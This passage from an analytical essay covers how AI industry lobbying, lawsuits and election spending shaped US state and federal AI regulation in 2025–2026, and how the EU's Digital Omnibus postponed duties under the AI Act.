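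The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side two weeks later. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that the department had never before intervened in a case against a state's AI rules. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. It said a deployer that saw different results for different groups would adjust its system by race or sex to avoid liability, so the law would cause the discrimination it was supposed to prevent. In the Justice Department's announcement (2026), an official called it illegal to make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

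The argument has some merit, since a company that fears being blamed for a disparity has a reason to remove it by any available means. But the act required reasonable care and did not require equal results. American employment law has also long held employers liable for some practices that disadvantage one group and have no business justification, so the department's reasoning would apply well beyond AI.

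No judge has decided whether it is right. Weiser agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to suspend enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on April 27. Under the agreement, Colorado may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the 14 days afterwards. The same applies to any replacement law passed in the same session. xAI does not have to file the request until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing its rules, and it had not filed by November 16. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing on those rules for October 26. The replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Colorado may be unable to enforce even this weaker law for some time afterwards.

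xAI has done worse when judges have considered its requests. In March 2026 a court refused to block a California law on disclosing training data, because the company had not shown that it was likely to win, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Another court has refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), the judge observed that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that it faced no irreparable harm. The claims differ from state to state, so these defeats do not show that Colorado would have won.

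### What the replacement removed

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, after it had passed both houses by large majorities.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Required of developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk-management programmes and impact assessments | Expected of deployers | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
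| Notice that AI is involved in a decision | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After a decision against someone | Correction of data; human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days; correction of data; human review if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after a 60-day chance to fix the problem |

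Under the new law, people must be told that a machine helped to reject them, but nobody has to check whether the machine rejects some groups more than others. Individuals can't see that pattern from their own cases. Suppose a hiring system turns down 60 percent of women and 40 percent of equally qualified men. Each rejected woman would get an explanation of her own case, but none of the explanations would reveal the difference in rejection rates.

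Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the replacement law divides liability under it between developer and deployer according to fault. A developer is generally not liable if a customer uses its system in a way the developer did not intend. But the law voids contract terms that shift liability for discrimination, so a powerful developer cannot make its customers accept all of it. If the 2025 deal collapsed over liability, the technology companies did not get everything they wanted.

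The retreat began before xAI sued, though the lawsuits probably added pressure. In March, weeks before xAI's suit, Polis published a plan that dropped bias audits and detailed mitigation plans, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports. His office said both consumer advocates and industry supported it. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, conceded in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive".

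Colorado is a difficult case for the circularity problem because the 2024 act burdened many organisations besides AI companies. Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) lists state and local governments among the organisations whose costs worried Polis. A law that creates work for every large employer will meet resistance however concentrated the AI industry is. Still, the result resembles those in California and New York, in that the duty to disclose survived but the duty to prevent harm was lost.

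### Two failures in Congress

While Colorado was revising its law, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from having such laws. In 2025 they put a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Senator Marsha Blackburn's change of mind mattered most. She is a Republican from Tennessee, which has a large music industry and a law protecting performers' voices from AI imitation. She had agreed with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main advocate, on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for child protection. She then withdrew her support and moved to strike the whole provision. Once Cruz had lost, he voted to strike it too, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it,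 so the count exaggerates how one-sided the fight had been. Blackburn's reversal also shows an established industry acting as countervailing power, since she had Tennessee's music business to defend.

House Republican leaders tried again late in the year, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December because they could not find enough support.

### What a president can do without a statute

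President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, but a president's order to his own officials does not, so the order works indirectly. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any money in a federal broadband programme that was not needed for building networks.

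Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his objections to each later federal move. The Justice Department's argument in Colorado fits his view. There was no federal AI statute for the state to contradict, so the department relied on equal protection.

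Federal pressure can help stop a state AI bill even without legal authority to block it. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, an AI bill there, and considered it "unfixable". The bill resembled California's SB 53 but also required a plan for protecting children who use chatbots. A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the White House with helping to stop it. The bill's author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, so the bill does not seem to have hurt him with his party's voters.

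On March 20 the White House sent Congress a framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement about AI. The draft asserts that a law like Colorado's 2024 act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had repealed that act seven weeks before the vote. EPIC told the commission that the agency has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts, though it could discourage a cautious legislature from passing a similar law.

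### A federal bill changes direction

Congress returned to the subject in June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while placing new duties on the largest developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). By then, the administration had become more receptive to safety rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability.

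Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state law so broadly. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which is in some ways stronger than the state laws it was meant to displace. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes yearly independent audits for large developers and continuing outside assessment for very large ones, those with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, while California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The secretary of commerce could also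 suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lindblom's theory predicts that proposals for this kind of power over a company's core decisions will fail or never reach a vote, so the bill is a good test of the theory.

In exchange, the July version would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States would have kept their general laws, their rules for organisations that use AI, and their protections for children.

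A safety advocate might accept that bargain if the federal law were well enforced. But much would depend on one new official in the Commerce Department, who would write the rules and license the outside assessors. This official could raise the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. For its first decade, the Sherman Act had almost nobody to enforce it. If the new law had the same problem, and states could no longer act, neither level of government would be policing the companies. The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law.

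On November 19 Trahan published a revised outline that replaces this clause with "floor preemption", which would leave in force state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Suppose a federal law gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York would keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but lose it if the rule were a ceiling. With a floor, companies in states with no rule would have to report within 15 days. Courts would still have to decide what "more protective" means, for example when a state has a shorter deadline but smaller fines. Trahan has not released the full text.

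As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. The commission's statement is still a proposal, and the court has not ruled in the Colorado case. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive.

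### The case for one national rule

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. A company that sells nationwide has to work out which of these laws apply to it and whether they conflict. The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so most of the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much growth would follow.

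Differing state rules burden small companies most. If complying with each state's law cost $100,000 a year, complying in all fifty states would cost $5 million. That is half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million a year, and could ruin it, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a frontier developer with $10 billion. This is a good argument for a single national rule on hiring software, for example, but a much weaker one for overriding state frontier safety laws, because those laws place most of their duties on very large companies and New York largely copied its law from California's.

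Supporters also worry about competition with other countries. A Justice Department official tied the Colorado suit to America's success in "the AI race", and Obernolte makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). State laws that required approval before each release could slow developers down, but the ones in force mostly require documents and reports, which are unlikely to decide a race that costs tens of billions of dollars.

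I think supporters' best argument would be about who gets to decide. Models reach users everywhere, so a strict California law may affect what Texans can use, although they have no vote there. The federal government also has classified intelligence and weapons laboratories, so it can assess some dangers that a state office cannot. Another weakness of states is that they compete for business, as New Jersey did when it took in Standard Oil. A national minimum would solve that problem without requiring Congress to stop any state from going further.

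### Why the level of government matters

Preemption matters to the circularity problem because reformers have had most of their success so far in the states. A developer that cannot give up the California market has to comply with the state's AI laws, defeat them in Sacramento or get the federal government to override them.

An industry would also find it harder to block safety bills in fifty legislatures than in one. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of defeating a bill in any given state, and ten states consider one. If the contests are independent, its chance of defeating all ten bills is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. A federal ceiling would replace the ten contests with one. Real contests are not independent, because the same lobbyists work in many states and legislators copy each other's bills. But copying also helps reformers, since a law passed in one state gives other states a text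 to start from.

Industry sometimes loses these contests outright. The CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May 2026, but he signed it. Governors, including Newsom and Hochul, have often been the industry's best hope, but they don't always side with it.

The executive branch has given opponents of state regulation a litigation task force, a threat to withhold money, support in xAI's lawsuit and a letter that helped to stop a bill in Utah. This does not show that companies bought any of that help. The administration had its own reasons, including its campaign against diversity programmes, which features throughout its case against Colorado. Congress has not passed anything that overrides a state law. It rejected a 10-year moratorium and a second attempt in the defence bill, and the leading House bill has changed from a three-year freeze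 to a narrower cap on what states may require, and then to a federal minimum that states may exceed.

Part of the explanation is that inaction usually favours those who prefer the status quo. Before the states began to legislate, AI companies could be content if Congress passed nothing. Now they need a federal statute to override state laws, and the many ways of stopping a bill in Congress work against them. The same obstacles also make it harder for Congress to impose new duties on them. Even if the next Congress passes a federal minimum standard, the bill will need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to overcome a veto.

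## AI money and data center votes in the 2026 US elections

The Congress that meets in January will decide whether federal law overrides the states' AI laws, and AI investors, executives and employees spent heavily to influence who was elected to it. They spent mainly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). The results are the most direct test so far of whether AI money can buy political outcomes.

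### Two networks and a model from crypto

The AI donors copied the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a super PAC called Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million helping candidates who favoured crypto and attacking those who did not. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* quotes a summary of the strategy: "if you are anti we will tear you apart". Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator whom Fairshake opposed, lost his seat that year. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, recalls that Fairshake took the credit almost immediately.

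Leading the Future, the first large AI network, started in August 2025 on the same plan. One of its founders, Josh Vlasto, had been Fairshake's spokesman. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and campaigns for stronger safeguards. Most figures below come from *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of Citation Needed's tracker, which is based on federal filings. The total for Anthropic's gifts comes from Transformer's tracker.

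| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna ($25 million together) | Anthropic ($40 million, to the nonprofit); Anthropic employees ($3.15 million, to the lead super PAC) |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
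| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Spending on federal races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, by late October |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

These sums are small for the industry behind them. The $79 million is about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its share sale, and about 2 percent of the more than $4 billion in advertising on House and Senate races reported in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Gordon Tullock's old puzzle of why firms spend so little on politics applies here too. Because the sums are so small, a failure in 2026 would be little evidence of what ten times as much money could do in 2028.

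### New York's 12th District

More than a quarter of the money went into one Democratic primary in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In November 2025, Leading the Future promised to keep him out of Congress and to do the same to other politicians like him.

It spent about $8.1 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him by Stan's figures, though other estimates are as low as $12 million. Including other safety groups, spending on his side totaled about $19 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores finished a close second in June to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote.

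At first sight the side with less than half the money won. But Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million behind Lasher, and anything spent against Bores helped Lasher too:

Money that helped Lasher: 8.1 + 10 = $18.1 million

Money that helped Bores: about $19 million

The two sides therefore had nearly equal funding, and Lasher was the favourite anyway, so the race is poor evidence that money can't move votes.

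The race is better evidence about what Leading the Future got for its $8.1 million. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety himself. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) adds that he supports a moratorium on building data centers, which Bores did not support. On election night, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that one could reasonably argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. Even if the attack defeated Bores, it replaced one supporter of AI regulation with another who may cost the industry more.

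Some of Bores's supporters say that the attack nearly elected him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto industry's election strategy does not work for AI. A backlash is plausible, since being a billionaire's enemy helps a candidate in a Democratic primary. But Bores also had about $19 million of friendly advertising, so polls from before and after the attack cannot separate its effect from that of the advertising in his favour.

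### November

The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, then pulled back. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told him the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on seats its candidates were almost certain to win.

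South Carolina was the main exception. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

Crypto spent far more money and did no better. Its super PACs spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with most of the AI or crypto money lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had such money and a result by the next morning. A super PAC's overall success rate means little because it can include many races that its candidates were already expected to win. By White's figures, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were in doubt.

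The election results alone do not show that AI money failed, because 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans, who received half of Leading the Future's spending. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993. One of the Senate seats was in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000. A national swing large enough to elect a Democrat to the Senate in Kansas is enough to explain why a Republican lost in South Carolina.

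The safety side's results also point to a swing against Republicans. Public First spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November in a district redrawn to favour his party. Its network also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost to a Democrat. Most Republicans funded by either AI camp lost.

AI may have contributed to the swing toward Democrats. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races. But AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, though it had risen faster than any other issue. To separate the effect of AI money from the effect of the swing, a researcher would have to compare Republicans who had AI money with similar Republicans who did not. So little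 was spent on contested seats that there may be too few cases to learn much.

The elections give no sign that AI money wins close races, and only weak evidence that it loses them. The mildest version of the circularity problem would be in doubt if heavy spending left votes unchanged or provoked an equal backlash. These results count somewhat against that version, but less than they would if the spending had been heavy.

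### Friends, fear and hidden donors

When a super PAC supports a candidate in a safe seat, it has a goal other than changing who wins. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the goal may be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", because a few members who can stop a bill may be as useful as many who can pass one. This could help the industry fend off new federal duties. It would help less with the industry's larger aim of overriding state laws, which requires a majority to pass a statute.

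The crypto model relies even more on fear. An $8 million attack on one candidate can make every member of Congress worry about being next. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Some Democrats seem to have understood the signal. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a warning that in many cases it would be "easier to say nothing".

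By November the threat was much less convincing. Nearly all of Leading the Future's spending against candidates had targeted Bores. A person familiar with the group's strategy said it was unlikely to repeat that kind of attack, according to *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, a Politico article reprinted by Encode AI. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah AI bill the White House had helped stop, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his primary by a wide margin. In the general election, Sledge noticed candidates competing to look tougher on AI.

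None of this rules out deterrence, because spending records don't show when a legislator quietly drops an AI bill. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, which it could spend on further attacks. If no attacks follow, the threat may have worked or its makers may have abandoned it, and Zingales's argument about officials' later jobs has the same weakness. A better test would be whether members from marginal seats now sponsor fewer AI bills than members from safe ones.

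The records are also incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks the disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. It has claimed to have raised $125 million, but its filings show only $80.8 million. The rest may be pledges or money for its nonprofit.

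The safety side is no more open about its donors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Jobs and Democracy, which ran most of the campaign for Bores, received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in the second quarter of 2026. Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors. Anthropic has disclosed its own gifts to the group, but by the end of June it had given only $20 million, which it barred the group from using to influence federal elections. Manhattan voters therefore could not find out who had paid for most of the largest campaign in their primary.

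The industry's candidates lost in contested races however much anyone spent, so hidden money cannot explain away those results. Hidden money matters more after the election, when voters who don't know who helped a new member of Congress will find it hard to tell whether that member is returning a favour.

### Is Anthropic's side a check on the industry?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, only the elite can raise its spending when it is losing. In Manhattan, Leading the Future's opponents could raise theirs too, and they outspent it by about two to one. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called Bores's loss a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money the AI safety movement could raise. He also claimed that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Kovacevich dismissed Carson's account as spin after a failure.

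Carson still has a point. A politician who expects $8 million of attacks will be less afraid if $15 million of help is likely to follow. One company's money offset another's in this race, and this could happen elsewhere. Such offsetting explains little about the rest of the elections, though, because in late June Kovacevich could not name another race in which the two camps had fought each other, and he doubted there would be one soon.

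Anthropic's part in this is less direct than the press first assumed. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction on the company's first gift and warned that Public First might prove a "paper tiger". Public First proved otherwise in the Bores race, partly because other people also gave money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) puts the group's total at four times Anthropic's contribution at the time. Anthropic's employees also gave $3.15 million to the lead super PAC, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. They gave another $263,000 to Bores's campaign and about $202,000 to that of Scott Wiener, the sponsor of California's AI bills.

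Even with the restriction, Anthropic's donation can also increase how much of other donors' money Public First Action may spend on elections. A nonprofit of its kind may not make elections its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election spending must be less than half of its total spending. If it spends Anthropic's $20 million on educating the public, it may spend almost $20 million from other donors on elections.

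Whether this counts as countervailing power depends on what it is supposed to check. Standard Oil's most effective enemies included other oil companies, so a rival inside the industry can check a dominant firm. Public First checks Leading the Future on safety rules for frontier models, but it is much less likely to check Anthropic. Critics say the policies Anthropic promotes would benefit its own business, and its leaked draft bill, which safety advocates thought too weak, gave them some support. If Anthropic decided that a strict rule threatened its lead, the safety side could lose its best-known donor just when it needed one.

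People with other complaints about AI have no such patron. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, campaigns for workers' rights as well as safety rules. It had nearly $400,000 at the end of June, when Leading the Future had $31.5 million. It later spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary. Buckhout lost, but Republicans lost heavily in that election, so the spending may not have decided her race. If the contest over AI policy is between two groups of AI donors, the questions on which they agree, such as whether to automate as much work as possible, may hardly come up. On that view, Anthropic's money both checks its rivals and concentrates power further.

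### Forty votes against data centers

On the same day as the Democratic sweep, voters in 10 states sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by CNBC's count (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire, 2026). The measures would restrict construction in various ways. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained of higher electricity bills, heavy water use and air pollution.

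The record probably overstates how united the country is. Towns that welcome a data center have no reason to hold a vote, so measures reach the ballot where people are already angry. In Utah's Republican primary, Congressman Blake Moore, who had declined to oppose a huge data center project, beat a challenger who had made it a central issue. But 40 out of 41 is far too lopsided for local disputes alone to explain.

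Olson's theory helps explain why the public did so well here. A lax rule on frontier models might harm each citizen a little, at some uncertain time, while a data center places a heavy burden on neighbours who know exactly where it is. Those neighbours also know one another, so they can organise easily. A ballot measure lets them decide the matter themselves, without relying on a legislator who needs donations or a governor who worries about investment. Few of these advantages apply to a law on, say, how companies test their models.

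Blocking a data center also does not by itself change what AI companies build. Suppose a company needs ten sites and has sixty to choose from. If forty towns refuse, it can still build all ten in the remaining towns, where the neighbours are less organised. If fifty-five refuse, only five sites are left, and AI development slows down. Forty local votes are probably closer to the first case, though a statewide moratorium like the one Lasher supports could make the second more likely.

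Even a real shortage of data centers would not redirect AI in the sense Acemoglu and Johnson mean. It would raise the price of computing for everyone, including a hospital that wants to help its nurses and a firm that wants to replace its clerks. The computing would go to whoever could pay the most, which could well be the firm. Towns can ask for better terms on water and electricity in return for permission to build, but they can hardly negotiate over how the models will be used.

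Polls suggest that many of these voters object to more than the buildings. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 percent of voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In a commentary on Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* page, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that the elections were not really about data centers and that voters want a pause on AI itself. The ballot measures can't confirm or refute this, because they were about construction. Transformer notes that Americans of all kinds tell pollsters they want more safeguards, but given AI's low place in the Blue Rose ranking, politicians who ignore them may not lose votes. Data centers may have become the main target because they give people with a vague dislike of AI something they can vote against.

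Lindblom's fear that business would teach citizens to want only what it was willing to give has not come true for data centers. The industry has responded by starting another super PAC, Building the Future, which is part of the Leading the Future network. In mid-October, the PAC began running advertisements for candidates who support data centers, and it spent $2.5 million.

### The fall in technology shares

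Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the elections. Smith, writing with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, treats the fall as a response to the new balance in Congress, although AI had rarely been the main issue of the campaign. If that is right, investors did not believe the industry had already secured the policies it wanted, or the result would not have mattered to them. It would also mean that they valued the politics of technology at roughly thirty thousand times what AI super PACs had spent.

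The cause is less certain than the timing, because a Democratic Congress could also change taxes and spending, and shares that had risen on high hopes for AI could have fallen on any bad news.

The sell-off came too late to affect the vote, but it matters more for the circularity problem whether it gives investors power over what Congress does next. Members who see it as a warning may soften their plans for AI, especially if their constituents' pensions depend on the same few companies. Investors would then have influenced policy without lobbying anyone. This is close to the structural power that Lindblom described, but his argument depends on firms investing less and hiring fewer people, and a lower share price does not necessarily cause either. Two weeks after the election, Anthropic still found buyers for more than $81 billion of its shares. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think the new Congress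 could bring tougher oversight of AI, so at least some observers do not expect the sell-off to deter it.

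## The European Union's AI Act and its postponement

The European Union passed the world's most comprehensive AI law in 2024 and loosened it in July 2026, six days before many of its main duties were to take effect. American technology companies and the Trump administration had pressed Europe to relax its rules, but Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and some European governments also wanted a delay, so it is hard to tell whose pressure led to the change.

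### What the Act requires

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have to agree on them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, with its duties starting in stages.

The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, which are much like the "consequential decisions" in Colorado's 2024 act. The second is AI that keeps regulated products such as medical devices and toys safe. A company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, make it accurate and secure, let people oversee it, and show that it meets these requirements before selling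 it.

Technical standards turn these general duties into specific tests. A company that follows the official standard for accuracy, for example, can presume that it has met the legal requirement. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what the law requires, and the regulator may disagree.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

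### The fight over general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft regulated AI by its use and had no special rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI objected when legislators began to add some. Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain a paper the company had sent to officials in September 2022 (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work.

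The text Parliament approved in June 2023 left out that amendment. It included a shorter list of duties for developers of powerful models, and OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported treating such models as a separate category. The company may have persuaded legislators, or they may have seen for themselves that the amendment would have covered almost every chatbot. Sam Altman had said in May that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, but he soon withdrew the remark.

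The next challenge came from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023, they proposed that developers of these models regulate themselves by publishing information and signing codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. Fortune (2023) suggested that the French and German governments were protecting their domestic AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, came close to saying this when he warned that Europe would not have "won much" if it had the best regulation but no companies.

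Mistral also had an advocate in Cédric O, President Macron's former minister for the digital economy, who now advised the company and owned part of it. He sat on a committee advising the French government on AI, and he helped organise a letter in which more than 150 executives called Parliament's draft too strict. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told TIME that Europe could prevent "US regulatory capture" only by regulating applications instead of models.

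The three governments lost on the main question, which was whether the duties on general-purpose models would be binding. They had asked for voluntary codes, but the final Act has binding duties, with fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, concludes that negotiators severely weakened these duties in December 2023. That may be true compared with Parliament's text.

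### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI passed its final vote in Parliament by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, and took effect on July 27, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains these changes, among others:

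| Subject | Act as passed in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties start August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties start August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Subject to the Act and to machinery law | Mostly left to machinery law, to which the Commission must add similar safeguards |
| AI that only assists users or improves performance | Sometimes unclear whether it was a "safety component", and so high-risk | Not a safety component unless its failure endangers people or property |
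| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Required from August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |

The delay will have effects beyond December 2027, because the duties mostly do not apply to systems already on the market. A company that has sold even one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. For example, a program for ranking job applicants that is first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply from its first sale under the original timetable, but now it may stay exempt for years. Firms that often redesign their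 software will lose the exemption sooner, which gives them a reason to put off improvements.

Members of Parliament added a new restriction, a ban on "nudification", to a bill meant to reduce AI companies' burdens. The ban followed worldwide outrage over sexual images that people had made with xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). It covers apps designed for the purpose, and also general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with them and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this.

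The Omnibus also gave more power to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. With some exceptions, the office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group. It also supervises AI within the largest online platforms and search engines, and it can inspect and fine companies. A large developer will therefore find it harder to benefit from a lenient national regulator.

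### Who asked for the delay

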